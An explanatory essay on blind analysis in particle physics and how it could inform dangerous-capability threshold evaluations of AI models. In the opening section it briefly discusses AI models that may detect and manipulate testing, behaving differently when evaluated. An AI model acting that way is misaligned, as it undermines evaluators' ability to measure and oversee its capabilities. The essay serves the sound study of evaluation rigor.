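# Blind analysis from particle physics as a model for AI evaluation

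## What are a blind analysis and a capability threshold evaluation?

In a blind analysis, scientists settle every choice in the analysis before they can see the result. The method is common in particle physics. A capability threshold evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model has reached a level of dangerous ability at which its developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. The two practices have separate histories, but in both, people make many decisions between the raw data and the verdict, and they usually care which verdict they reach.

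### Dunnington's hidden angle

In 1932 the physicist Frank Dunnington measured e/m, the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. In his experiment, the value of e/m was proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector, which needed to be about 340 degrees. Dunnington asked his machinist to make the angle close to 340 degrees but not exactly that, and he left it unmeasured. He could take data and work out corrections, but, as Klein and Roodman explain in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, he could not calculate e/m from the data. He measured the angle accurately only when the analysis was complete and he was ready to publish, according to Roodman's shorter review, *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*.

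A one-degree uncertainty in an angle near 340 degrees leaves an uncertainty of about 0.3 percent in e/m. Dunnington therefore knew all along roughly what his answer would be, but he didn't know the last digits, which would determine whether it agreed with other people's values.

He did this because "it is easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value." Experimenters cannot change nature, he wrote, but they can look for the corrections that move a result in the direction they want. Physicists now call this experimenter's bias, the unintended influence of an analyst's expectations or wishes on a result.

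Roodman defines a blind analysis as a measurement that physicists make without looking at the answer. More strictly, it is an analysis whose choices are all final before the analysts can see the result. Analysts freeze the analysis when they declare those choices final, and they unblind it, or "open the box", when they reveal the result. Dunnington froze his analysis when he judged it complete and unblinded it by measuring the angle. Until then, he could see his readings, their scatter and his corrections, and the angle was the only number he lacked. Later physicists have hidden other things, and Klein and Roodman classify the methods by what is hidden: the events that might be the sought effect, the numerical answer, the number of events, or part of the data.

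The word "blind" is more familiar from drug trials, where it means something different. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the clinicians know which patients are getting the drug and which a placebo. The organisers hide the assignment because knowing it can change what they are trying to measure. A patient who expects to improve may report feeling better, and a doctor who knows which patients got the drug may question those patients differently.

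The classic case of this kind of leak is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums in the early twentieth century. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst proposed a trial in which nobody in the room knew both numbers, and Hans could no longer answer correctly. He had been picking up cues that the onlookers did not know they were giving. Dunnington's expectations could affect his handling of the data but not the electrons themselves, so he hid the answer from himself. Among medical trials, those that also keep their statisticians blind until the analysis is over come closest to what physicists do.

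The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes AI as a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A model that behaves differently under test is more like Clever Hans, the horse that responded to its questioners' cues, than like the electrons in Dunnington's experiment. Hiding the score from the evaluators does not stop the model from changing its behavior.

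### Events, cuts and two kinds of error

Dunnington was measuring one quantity. Many particle physics experiments instead search for something rare that may not exist, and most of the field's working vocabulary comes from these searches. An event is a detector's record of one occurrence, such as the decay of a single particle. Suppose physicists are looking for a decay that current theory forbids. A handful of events might be the real thing, which physicists call the signal. Many more will be background, meaning events that look like the signal but have another cause, such as an ordinary decay in which the detector misidentified a particle. To separate signal from background, analysts apply cuts, which are rules that keep or discard events according to a measured property, such as their total energy. The signal region is the part of the data where the signal would appear.

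Background fluctuates even when physicists understand it perfectly. If an experiment produces 100 background events on average, one run may give 93 and the next 108. The typical spread is the square root of the average, here 10, and physicists call that spread one standard deviation, or one "sigma". To express how far an excess stands out, Klein and Roodman divide it by the spread of the background:

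S = N(signal) / √N

If physicists expect 100 events and count 130, the excess of 30 is 3 sigma. On the usual bell-curve approximation, chance alone produces an excess that large about once in 700 tries. Particle physicists usually want 5 sigma, about one chance in 3.5 million, before they claim a discovery.

The formula also shows why cuts matter. With 100 signal events among 10,000 background events, S is 100/√10,000, or 1 sigma, which nobody would notice. A cut that keeps 80 of the signal events and only 400 of the background events raises S to 80/√400, or 4 sigma. Often a range of cut positions gives nearly the same sensitivity, but the measured result varies from one position to the next. An analyst who can see the result can let it influence the choice of position, knowingly or not.

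Physicists separate two kinds of error. Statistical error comes from chance fluctuations in a limited amount of data, and it shrinks as the data grow. Four times as many events cut it in half, relative to the total. Systematic error comes from a flaw in the apparatus, the method or the assumptions, and it pushes all the data the same way. In Dunnington's experiment, the scatter between repeated readings was statistical. A mistake of one degree in measuring the angle would have been a systematic error, shifting every value of e/m by the same 0.3 percent no matter how many readings he took. Physicists normally estimate the size of each systematic error and widen the stated uncertainty to match. Klein and Roodman argue that nobody can estimate the size of experimenter's bias, so physicists have to prevent it instead.

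### Testing a model against a threshold

Several developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, have published policies on dangerous capabilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes the approach these policies share. The developer specifies in advance some abilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, then tests whether a model has any of them.

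OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offers a current example in its rules on cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. The company will not release a model at High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at Critical it requires safeguards during development too, whatever its release plans. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives the substance of the Critical cyber level in the version dated April 2025. A model can reach it in either of two ways:

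- Using tools but no human help, the model finds unknown software flaws ("zero-days") of every severity and builds working exploits for them, across many hardened, critical systems in the real world.
- Starting from only a high-level goal, the model plans a new attack on a hardened target and carries it out from start to finish.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In late October, Help Net Security was still using the April 2025 version to explain OpenAI's decisions.

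That threshold leaves open how many systems count as "many" and how often an attack must succeed. Evaluators have to turn the words into tasks and the tasks into a score, and developers differ in how much of this they specify beforehand. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template from a research organisation that tests AI models, specifies nearly all of it: a developer lists benchmarks with a score for each, and a model counts as below the threshold only if it underperforms every one. Anthropic, by contrast, writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and instead asks for a strong overall argument. This approach may be sensible while the science is young, but it leaves less of the evaluation to freeze in advance.

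With the threshold stated, evaluators choose tasks. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common approaches:

- Evaluators may compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough.
- They may test for a single ability that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as the laboratory skills a novice would need to make a biological weapon.
- They may simulate a large part of an attack from end to end.

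To test for OpenAI's cyber threshold, evaluators might give the model a copy of a well-defended program and ask for a working exploit. Any such task is a stand-in for the real harm, and the evaluators have to argue that it is a good one.

The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators try to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools and training. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, but also because it had poor instructions, did not have a tool it needed, or refused. The METR template therefore commits a developer to try several agent scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), train the model to use tools, and read through its attempts for simple failures. This takes time, and developers do not always do it. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting,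 in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the evaluator keeps the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

Evaluators then run each task, usually many times, because a model's output varies between attempts. Every run produces a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did, which is roughly analogous to an event in physics. Evaluators may discard runs in which a tool crashed, much as physicists use a cut to discard events. This analogy does not describe how AI developers themselves think about their tests.

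A scoring rule turns each transcript into a success, a failure or a number. Many transcripts are easy to score, but for some, a person has to decide what counts. For example, the model may have crashed the target program without gaining control of it, or found a real flaw but exploited it only after a hint.

Evaluators can use the scores to compute an upper confidence bound, the highest success rate that still fits the data at a stated level of confidence. Suppose the model fails all 50 attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 5.8 percent, so the evaluators can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is lower than that. One success in 50 raises the bound to about 9 percent, and two raise it to about 12 percent. If the evaluators have set the threshold at a success rate of 10 percent, one success still gives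 them a rule-out, a finding that the model is below the threshold with stated confidence, but two successes do not. This means the verdict can depend on how somebody scores a single doubtful transcript.

The bound covers only statistical error and assumes that the runs are independent. Weak elicitation is a systematic error that lowers the model's chance of success in every run. If the prompt is poor, 500 runs will give a tighter bound, but on a lower success rate than the model could reach with a better prompt.

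The final step is the decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership then decides. OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic went further in its first policy, promising to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version in force since July 2026 no longer binds Anthropic to follow the policy's strictest recommendations unilaterally.

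In practice, these steps can overlap. OpenAI first said that its Astra model might reach the Critical cyber threshold. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, the company wrote that after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, it now believed Astra met the threshold. This finding brought stricter obligations on OpenAI, so there is little reason to suspect that the company's wishes biased its analysis. Physicists would still call this an open analysis, because OpenAI had a public estimate of the answer while it was still testing.

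Some threshold decisions hardly involve a score. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of this threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By 10 November it was treating the current threshold as met, according to *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, an article in the Romanian outlet Playtech that cites Gizmodo's account of Anthropic's stock-market filing. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had warned in the same filing only that it might be getting close. Blind analysis has little to offer here, because a judgement about the pace of a whole company's research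 has no single result to hide. It fits better where an evaluation ends in a count of successes, as a cyber test can.

Dunnington could finish nearly everything because only the angle was missing. A capability threshold evaluation starts with a stated threshold, proceeds through tasks, elicitation, runs, transcripts and scoring, and ends with a bound and a decision. Which of these steps could the evaluators complete before anyone knows how the model did against the threshold?

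## Why did physicists start hiding their own results?

For half a century, few physicists copied Dunnington. According to Klein and Roodman, they ran "open" experiments through most of the field's history, adjusting cuts, measuring backgrounds and estimating systematic errors while watching how the answer changed. An analyst who can see the answer can notice when it makes no sense, and can look harder at a result that contradicts earlier work. But how hard the analyst looks then depends on the answer, and Klein and Roodman describe three ways this can bias a measurement.

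### Three ways to bend a result

The mildest form of bias occurs when an analyst chooses among equally good cut positions while able to see how each one moves the answer. A favorable choice shifts the result by no more than about the statistical error, but a typical analysis has many cuts, so the shifts can add up.

Klein and Roodman work out how the gains add up. Suppose there is no signal, and N background events lie in the signal region before any cuts. In an unlimited amount of data, cut number i would pass a fraction Aᵢ of such events. Because the analyst tuned it on this particular data set, it passes a slightly larger fraction here, A′ᵢ. After all the cuts, the analyst expects N∏Aᵢ events (∏ means multiplying together the values for every cut) but finds N∏A′ᵢ. Dividing the excess by the square root of the expected number gives the size of the false signal:

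S = (∏(A′ᵢ/Aᵢ) − 1) × √(N∏Aᵢ)

Their example has 2,500 events and ten cuts that each pass 90 percent. The cuts should leave about 872 events, with a typical spread of about 30. If tuning adds an average of 1 percent per cut, so that each passes 90.9 percent, the excess compounds to 10.5 percent and the analyst finds about 963 events. The extra 91 events produce a false signal of roughly 3 sigma.

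Klein and Roodman warn that an average bias of 1 percent is not easy to reach. Chance alone moves the number of events passing the first cut by only about 0.7 percent, so the analyst would have to tune hard or start from a lucky upward fluctuation. In *Blind Analyses*, Oser (2010) simulates lighter tuning. A graduate student with the same 2,500 events and ten cuts varies each cut only between 0.88 and 0.92 and picks the value that makes the signal look strongest. On 1,000 simulated data sets containing only background, this procedure produced an average signal of 1.1 sigma and raised the chance of a 3-sigma result from 0.2 percent to 4.5 percent, about twenty times the chance without tuning.

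The bias comes from fitting the cuts to one data set, so the false signal tends to disappear when physicists apply the same cuts to new data. Something like this happened to the zeta, a particle that the Crystal Ball experiment in Hamburg reported in 1984. Barlow (2025), in *A History of Disasters*, puts the original signal at 4.2 sigma. Harrison, in *Blind Analysis*, writes that the group chose its cuts while looking at the data, including some oddly specific limits on the number of particles in an event and some "tuning" cuts. The peak vanished when physicists removed the most effective cut. The collaboration then analyzed a second batch of data blind and found no zeta. The new data might have exposed the false signal even without blinding, since a chance bump seldom appears twice in the same place.

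The danger is cruder in searches for rare processes, because a few events can decide the result and the analyst can inspect each one. Almost any event looks odd in some way. Harrison gives the example of dropping an event because one of its tracks lies 2 sigma from what the detector should record for that type of particle. That may be a sound reason, but the analyst might not have looked for it if the event had fallen outside the signal region.

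Dropping events makes a limit look better than it should. If physicists expect no background and see one event, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the true average is below about 4.7 events. If they find a reason to discard that event, the limit falls to 3.0. Keeping doubtful events raises the limit and can create a signal. Klein and Roodman consider this kind of selection perhaps the most dangerous of the three.

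Analysts can also select whole runs, meaning separate periods of data-taking. In the 1960s a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was studying a short-lived particle called the A2. The particle should have appeared as a single peak in a plot of its mass, but the group saw two peaks with a dip between them. The dip was six standard deviations deep, according to Demortier's *Real, False and Missed Discoveries in High Energy Physics* (2008). Theorists spent several years trying to explain the split, while other experiments failed to find it. Harrison reports that the group's spokesman revealed at a 1971 conference in Washington that one of its cuts, supposedly based on running conditions, had removed whole runs in which the split did not appear. Oser explains that this could happen without fraud because the detector was so complicated that the group could always find something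 wrong with a run. Six standard deviations is well past the usual threshold for a discovery, but the calculation assumes that nobody selected data because it showed the effect.

The last of the three is stopping bias, which means ending the search for errors when the result looks right. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, but physicists wrongly believe it is 7. An analysis contains two mistakes, each of which lowers the result by 3, so the first answer is 4. That looks wrong, so the analyst searches for errors, correctly fixes one mistake and gets 7. Because 7 is the expected value, the analyst stops searching and publishes the result with the second mistake still in it.

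Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas may have stopped looking for errors too soon in 1915. They magnetized an iron cylinder and measured how much it twisted, which let them compare its magnetism with the angular momentum of its electrons. Theory at the time predicted a ratio of 1 in suitable units, and they measured 1.02 ± 0.10. As later experimenters removed systematic errors, their results converged on 2, the correct value, so the 1915 result was wrong by about ten times its stated uncertainty. Oser says that Einstein and de Haas knew about difficulties such as stray magnetic fields, but thought they had them under control once their result agreed with the theory.

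Roodman concludes that agreement with earlier results or theory carries no real information about whether an analysis is correct. Taken literally, that is too strong, since an answer a thousand times larger than everyone else's is a good reason to suspect a bug. The harm comes from looking for bugs only when the answer is surprising. This is stopping bias, which Klein and Roodman think is probably the most common kind of bias in their field.

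### What the old measurements show

Physicists can't know what past experimenters were thinking, so they have looked for signs of bias in published measurements. If analysts drift toward accepted values, new measurements should be closer to older ones than to the true value.

The speed of light is the best-known case. Klein and Roodman point to four measurements from 1930 to 1940 that were about 17 kilometers per second off the later, far more precise value. The gap is only about 0.006 percent of the speed of light, but Oser notes that several of the measurements are multiple standard deviations from the true value. R. T. Birge, who reviewed the experiments in 1957, suspected that an investigator keeps looking for errors "until he gets a result close to the accepted value. Then he stops!" Klein and Roodman note that this was speculation.

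They also made a test of their own, on 83 measurements of four quantities:

- the lifetime of the neutron
- the lifetime of a short-lived kaon
- the mass of the lambda particle
- a ratio that describes how neutrons decay

Their measure was chi-squared. To calculate it, one divides each measurement's distance from a reference value by the measurement's stated uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up. If the measurements scatter as much as their uncertainties imply, the total should be close to the number of independent measurements, called the degrees of freedom. With 83 degrees of freedom, a total between about 70 and 96 would be unremarkable.

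The measurements had a chi-squared of 131.2 against the averages published before each experiment and 249.7 against the 2004 averages. Both values are too high, so the stated uncertainties were probably too small, but the measurements lie much closer to the earlier averages than to the 2004 ones.

Klein and Roodman call the effect "not striking" and admit that they selected the measurements. They also offer explanations that don't involve experimenters' wishes. Experimenters may have shared a technique with an unnoticed flaw, or they may all have lacked a correction that physicists worked out only later. Either would make successive results agree with one another but not with the modern value. The shared-technique explanation fits the speed of light less well, because the four low results came from different techniques.

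Bias can also show up as too much agreement. Honest measurements should scatter, so a very small chi-squared is suspicious. Roodman looked at measurements of the lifetime ratio of two kinds of B meson and found a chi-squared of 4.5 for 13 degrees of freedom. A value that low should occur only 1.5 percent of the time. Harrison found an even tighter cluster among results from LEP, a collider at CERN, with a chi-squared of 0.92 for 7 degrees of freedom, which should happen by chance about once in 250 times. He leaves open whether the experimenters had overestimated their errors, had drifted toward each other's results, or had produced many ordinary sets of measurements from which he happened to pick an unusual one. Klein and Roodman also cite a fit to solar neutrino data with a chi-squared of 70.2 for 81 degrees of freedom, but this is weak evidence, since chance gives a value that low about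 one time in five.

None of these statistics can distinguish bias from other explanations. The split A2 is more persuasive than any of them, because the group's own spokesman described how the data selection had worked. But the argument for hiding results didn't need proof that bias was common, because nobody can quantify bias and add it to the stated uncertainty. Harrison adds that the mere possibility of bias lowers confidence in a result, even when the analysts did nothing wrong.

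### The free-quark dispute

The first serious proposal to blind a disputed particle physics result came out of a search for free quarks. Quarks make up protons and neutrons, and they carry one-third or two-thirds of the electron's charge. Physicists believe that quarks exist only in bound combinations whose total charge is a whole number. Finding an isolated object with a charge of one-third would have been a major discovery.

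William Fairbank, a Stanford physicist known for his low-temperature experiments, looked for fractional electric charges in matter. His group levitated small niobium balls in a magnetic field and measured their charge from how they moved in an oscillating electric field. In 1977, LaRue, Fairbank and Hebard reported on eight balls in *Evidence for the Existence of Fractional Charge on Matter*. The three they had heated on tungsten had charges of +0.337, −0.001 and −0.331, in units of the electron's charge. The five they had heated on niobium had charges near zero.

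The Stanford group presented the result to a packed room after twelve years of work, and many physicists decided to wait and see, according to Physics Today's *Stanford group shows apparent evidence for quarks* (1977). Europhysics News (1977) pointed out that one of the balls had lost its fractional charge after handling. At Stanford, the first student to work on the experiment had concluded that systematic errors prevented a reliable result, and a second student reported the fractional charges, as Meyer, Cabrera and Michelson recount in *William Martin Fairbank Sr* (2011).

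Luis Alvarez, a Nobel laureate in particle physics, saw a more specific weakness. The group corrected its raw data in several ways and decided which runs to accept, as Lyons explains in *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016). Anyone making those decisions could see whether a ball's charge was heading toward one-third. Alvarez suggested adding a random number, unknown to the experimenters, to each measured charge and subtracting it only after they had corrected and selected the data. He probably had Dunnington in mind, since Roodman cites Alvarez's memoir as a source on Dunnington's hidden angle.

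Oser says the group tried this on new data, and after unblinding, the charges no longer clustered at one-third. The sources disagree about what followed, though physicists often tell the story as a clear success for blind analysis. Lyons writes that the group published no further results on free quarks. Physics Today's *William M. Fairbank* (1991), an obituary by three of his colleagues, lists reports in 1977, 1981 and 1986 and says all three gave strong statistical evidence for charges of one-third. Oser places the proposal after the 1981 report, so at least one positive report seems to have followed it. A blog post, *The Strange Story of Free Fractional Charge* (2013), says the published blind results came with a warning that students had set up the apparatus incorrectly. If so, the blind run was a poor test of the earlier claim, because a faulty set-up could have hidden a real effect.

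Meyer and colleagues report that a later Stanford student could not reproduce Fairbank's result with the same apparatus, and several experiments elsewhere did not confirm it. In 2002 *Large bulk matter search for fractional charge particles*, the largest search up to that time, found none in silicone oil. Physicists have good reason to think that Fairbank was wrong, but much less evidence that selection bias was the reason.

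### How the practice spread

Accounts differ on which physicists first hid their own results, partly because they count different things. Lyons credits Alvarez. Klein and Roodman trace the modern practice to around 1990 and E791, a search at Brookhaven National Laboratory for a decay that current theory forbids, although they say physicists had discussed the idea at least ten years earlier. Before E791, a group at Irvine, California, tested Newton's law of gravity while hiding the exact value of one of its test masses from itself. In its 1985 paper, the group explained that it wanted to prevent a "slackening of analysis effort" once the answer began to look right. These inventions were mostly independent, and the number of blind experiments grew steadily after E791.

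Large collaborations often had a particular reason to worry about bias. KTeV, which studied a subtle difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays, followed two earlier experiments that disagreed by about 2.5 sigma, so any answer would have favored one side. BABAR, an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, was looking for a related effect in B mesons, and other measurements had already led physicists to expect a value near 0.7. According to Roodman, who worked on BABAR, the collaboration had reservations at first but came to treat blind analysis as standard.

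Klein and Roodman connect the change to experiments becoming larger, longer and more expensive. When other laboratories could repeat a measurement in a year or two, they would soon catch a biased result. With the newer experiments, a wrong answer could stand for many years, mislead theorists, or lead someone to build a new experiment to follow it up.

Something similar happened in astronomy in the 1980s, when many groups reported high-energy gamma rays from an object called Cygnus X-3, typically at 3 or 4 sigma. Results at very different energies even fitted a single smooth curve. Researchers then built far more sensitive detectors, analyzed the data blind and found no signal. Oser says the source might have switched off just as the new detectors started, but he thinks the early signals more likely came from chance and repeated searching. Several independent groups had made errors in the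 same direction, so replication had not protected them.

Oser gives the same answer to colleagues who think they can skip blinding because they publish their data or because several teams analyze it. A whole community can share an expectation, and a second team that gets the same result as the first may stop looking for mistakes, even if that result is wrong. Klein and Roodman also prefer blinding to duplicate analyses as a guard against bias, although they consider duplicates a powerful way to find errors and see no conflict in using both.

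In 2010 Oser said he had seen more acrimony about blind analysis than about almost any other topic in physics. Some physicists objected that it was slow. Others asked how they would know, working blind, whether they had the right answer, and Oser remarks that raising this objection aloud often settled the argument in favor of blinding. In 2012 Lyons wrote in *Discovery or fluke* that many experiments used the method. In Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*, Roodman calls blind analyses "pretty standard" in particle physics, though the same article notes that some scientists still doubt they are necessary. The method took hold most firmly in searches for rare decays like E791's, where physicists know in advance where a signal would appear and can hide that part of the data.

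## How does hiding the signal region work?

E791 searched for long-lived neutral kaons decaying into an electron and a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, does not allow this decay, so a single convincing event would have been evidence of new physics. Klein and Roodman point out that with flexible final cuts, the group could easily have missed a discovery by removing events "suspiciously" close to the edge of the signal region. The group hid that region from itself until its cuts were final.

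### E791 step by step

The group first worked out where the decay would show up, using two measured quantities. One was the combined mass of the muon and the electron, calculated from their energies and momenta. If a kaon decayed into only these two particles, their combined mass should equal the kaon's mass, about 498 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit physicists use for mass). The other was the square of the pair's momentum at right angles to the kaon beam, which should be close to zero if no particle is missing. On a plot of one quantity against the other, real decays would fall in a small box, and the group kept the contents of that box hidden.

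Most of the background near the box came from a common decay into a pion, an electron and a neutrino, in which the pion turned into a muon in flight. The detector recorded a muon and an electron, but the neutrinos escaped with some of the energy, so these events usually had a mass that was too low.

The group then tuned its cuts on a sideband, the events with a transverse momentum above 12 MeV, where real decays would almost never land. The group could see how much background each cut removed without learning anything about the answer. Physicists doing such searches use simulated decays to find out how much signal a cut would lose.

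The experimenters then froze the analysis. Kaon experiments usually make one more check at this point, according to *Kaon Rare Decays*, a review of the field. They predict the background in regions outside the box, compare the predictions with the events they see there, and only then open the box. BABAR had a formal version of this step. Harrison writes that analysts presented their expected background, signal efficiency, sensitivity and systematic errors to a working group, which gave or refused permission to unblind.

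When E791 opened its box, it found no events. The decay could still happen, but only rarely. An experiment that should record 2.3 events on average will record none 10 percent of the time, so zero events gives an upper limit of 2.3 at 90 percent confidence. Allowing for the number of kaon decays it could have detected, the group reported in *Improved upper limit on the branching ratio B (K0L ---> mu+- e-+)* (1993) that fewer than 3.9 in every 100 billion of these kaons decay this way. Combining this result with earlier data lowered the limit to 3.3.

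### What the method needs

Klein and Roodman give two conditions for using a hidden box. Physicists must know where the signal would appear, and they must be able to estimate the background inside the box without looking. E791 met the first condition because the kaon's mass and the beam's direction determined where the signal would appear.

The second condition usually depends on the sidebands. Suppose 1,000 events have high transverse momentum, and 20 of them have a mass in the signal range. Another 50 events have low transverse momentum and a mass outside that range. If the ratio of 20 to 980 also holds at low transverse momentum, the box should contain about one background event (50 × 20/980).

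This calculation assumes that the two quantities are uncorrelated, which Harrison says physicists can check with simulation. The assumption could easily fail in a search like E791's. When the neutrinos carry off little energy, they also leave little transverse momentum behind, so the events closest to the right mass may also have the lowest transverse momentum. The sideband would then predict too little background.

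Analysts can also overfit a sideband. If they tune cuts until the last few sideband events disappear, they may only have fitted a chance fluctuation, in which case the box will hold more background than they expect. Harrison recommends tuning on half of the sideband data and half of the simulated data, then using the other halves to predict the background and measure the signal efficiency.

The hidden box should be larger than the final signal region because analysts can shrink the region while blind but cannot safely enlarge it, since they have already seen the events just outside the box. Harrison adds that the detector measures some real signal events imprecisely, and these could fall outside a tight box, among data the analysts are allowed to see. E871, the successor to E791, used a larger box, and a plot in *Quark Mixing Matrix Studies and Lepton Flavor Violation Searches* shows its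 excluded region with a smaller contour for the signal. Ambrose et al., in *New Limit on Muon and Electron Lepton Number Violation*, report that E871 also found no events and lowered the limit to 4.7 per trillion decays, about eight times tighter than E791's.

*DarkSide-50 532-day Dark Matter Search with Low-Radioactivity Argon* (2018) describes a more elaborate version, with a box larger than any final search region the team expected to use. The team hid events in the box even if they failed major cuts, and used a random fraction of hidden events to obscure the number of possible candidates. It then opened regions outside the search region in stages, first to study particular backgrounds and later to test its predictions.

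Physicists doing a blind analysis can still look at data. Klein and Roodman say that in most experiments, physicists can watch the live displays during data-taking without learning anything about the result. They make an exception for open-ended searches for strange events, because someone who has noticed a few odd events on a screen will find it hard to design an analysis that leaves them out.

### Looking at a small part of the data

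With a hidden box, analysts must rely on their predictions about a region they have never seen. Prescaling lets them look at some real data first. They develop the whole analysis on a small, known fraction of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest. A false signal created by tuning should fade there, as the zeta did in new data.

Physicists can combine the two methods. E888, another Brookhaven experiment, hid its signal region but let its analysts see 10 percent of the data inside it. LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, used 10 percent of its data to optimize a search for short bursts and then excluded that sample from the final result. MiniBooNE, a neutrino experiment, opened only 0.5 percent of its data and also used a hidden box.

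Klein and Roodman list three assumptions behind prescaling:

- **The choice of sample is unbiased.** A random choice is safest. Taking only periods when the detector was recording events at a high rate would be a poor choice.
- **The sample is like the rest of the data.** Detectors change over time, and parts of them sometimes go offline, so the sample has to cover all the conditions. If events are related in time, analysts should sample blocks of data instead of single events.
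- **The sample is the right size.** It must be large enough to reveal the backgrounds, but small enough not to bias the result for the full data set.

They concede that the last assumption is, strictly speaking, almost always false. Suppose analysts find no background events in a 10 percent sample. At 90 percent confidence, the true average for that sample could still be as high as 2.3 events, which would mean about 21 events in the other 90 percent. That is a very weak guarantee for a search that expects one or two signal events.

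If analysts need a sample larger than about 30 percent of the data to measure their backgrounds, Klein and Roodman say they should in principle leave it out of the final result. To see why, suppose tuning has created a false 3-sigma excess in a sample that makes up a fraction f of the data, and the rest has no excess. If the analysts keep the sample, the full data set has a false excess of 3 × √f sigma. That is 1.6 sigma for a 30 percent sample, enough to distort a conclusion. It is still 0.95 sigma for a 10 percent sample, so LIGO had good reason to discard its sample even though it was well under 30 percent.

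*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) is stricter, requiring analysts to omit any data they used for tuning, whatever the fraction, before they call the analysis fully blind. This reduces sensitivity, but analysts can limit the loss by deciding the fraction in advance.

Prescaling also protects against fewer biases than a hidden box does. Klein and Roodman say that prescaling alone prevents only the tuning of cuts to fluctuations. Analysts still get a rough answer from the sample, so stopping bias remains possible.

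### The Higgs search

The best-known use of a hidden region is the 2012 search for the Higgs boson, then the last undetected particle in the Standard Model. Two collaborations at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, had each seen an excess of about 3 sigma in their 2011 data, at a mass of 124–126 GeV (one GeV is 1,000 MeV). In the popular version, given by Symmetry, the researchers then hid the range around the excess, checked their model on the remaining data, and finally looked at the hidden range, but the collaborations' own papers describe two rather different procedures.

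CMS comes closer to the popular version. In *Higgs Turns 10*, Landsberg (2022) recalls from his time as the collaboration's physics coordinator that CMS hid the data between 110 and 140 GeV. Its detector could measure the mass to within 1 or 2 GeV in the best channels, so this region was many times wider than the expected peak. In *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012), the collaboration says it had "formally approved and fixed" its procedures before it examined the signal region, and that its earlier analyses had followed similar but less formal procedures.

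CMS opened the signal region on 15 June 2012, using about 80 percent of the data it later published. Yang (2015), in *Observation and Measurement of a Standard Model Higgs Boson-like Diphoton Resonance*, describes two teams working independently on the final plots the night before. The two most sensitive channels, in which the Higgs decays into two photons or four leptons (electrons or muons), both had a peak at 125 GeV. The collaboration then added the remaining data without changing its selections, and the five decay channels together gave 5.0 sigma.

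CMS's main two-photon analysis gave 4.1 sigma. An analysis that modeled the background from sidebands gave 4.6, and one with simpler selection criteria gave 3.7. All three were reasonable, so a team that chose its headline analysis after seeing the numbers could have gained half a sigma.

ATLAS hid a mass range in only one of its new analyses. In *Observation of a New Particle* (2012), the collaboration says it re-optimized its two-photon and four-lepton searches using simulation and froze them before looking at any 2012 data. In a third channel, where the Higgs decays into two W bosons, it hid the region where a Higgs of 110–140 GeV would appear until its background predictions agreed with control samples. *A Brief History for the Search and Discovery of the Higgs Particle* (2014) describes celebrations in several ATLAS groups after the unblinding. On 25 June a graduate student presented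 a combined signal of 5.08 sigma.

Neither collaboration could be fully blind to the 2011 data, because both re-analyzed those data with revised cuts after they knew where the excess was. The 2012 data were a cleaner test because nobody had seen them when the collaborations fixed the new cuts.

Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, argues that physicists could easily have discovered the Higgs without blinding once they had enough data. He is probably right, since two experiments found a strong peak at nearly the same mass. The Higgs search is good evidence that very large collaborations can work blind under intense competition, but not that an open analysis would have gone wrong.

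### Where a hidden box fails

The Higgs search was also unusually well suited to a hidden region. Theory did not predict the particle's mass, but earlier experiments had excluded most of the possible range, and physicists knew how the particle should behave. When they search for a new particle without such limits on its mass, there is no obvious region to hide.

Searches for a particle of unknown mass may need protection most. A 3-sigma fluctuation is rare at any one mass, but if a peak could appear in 50 separate places, chance alone will produce at least one that large in about 1 in 15 searches. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and tuning the cuts to whichever bump looks best makes it worse. Klein and Roodman think only one of the methods they review, developing the analysis on part of the data, is readily usable here. They think it may prevent some purely statistical artifacts.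 Roodman adds that if physicists can estimate the background independently of the region they are searching, they can still set their cuts without looking for bumps. *A Direct Detection Search for Hidden Sector New Particles* (2021), a proposal to look for particles between 3 and 60 MeV, lists the hidden box and prescaling as options but does not choose between them.

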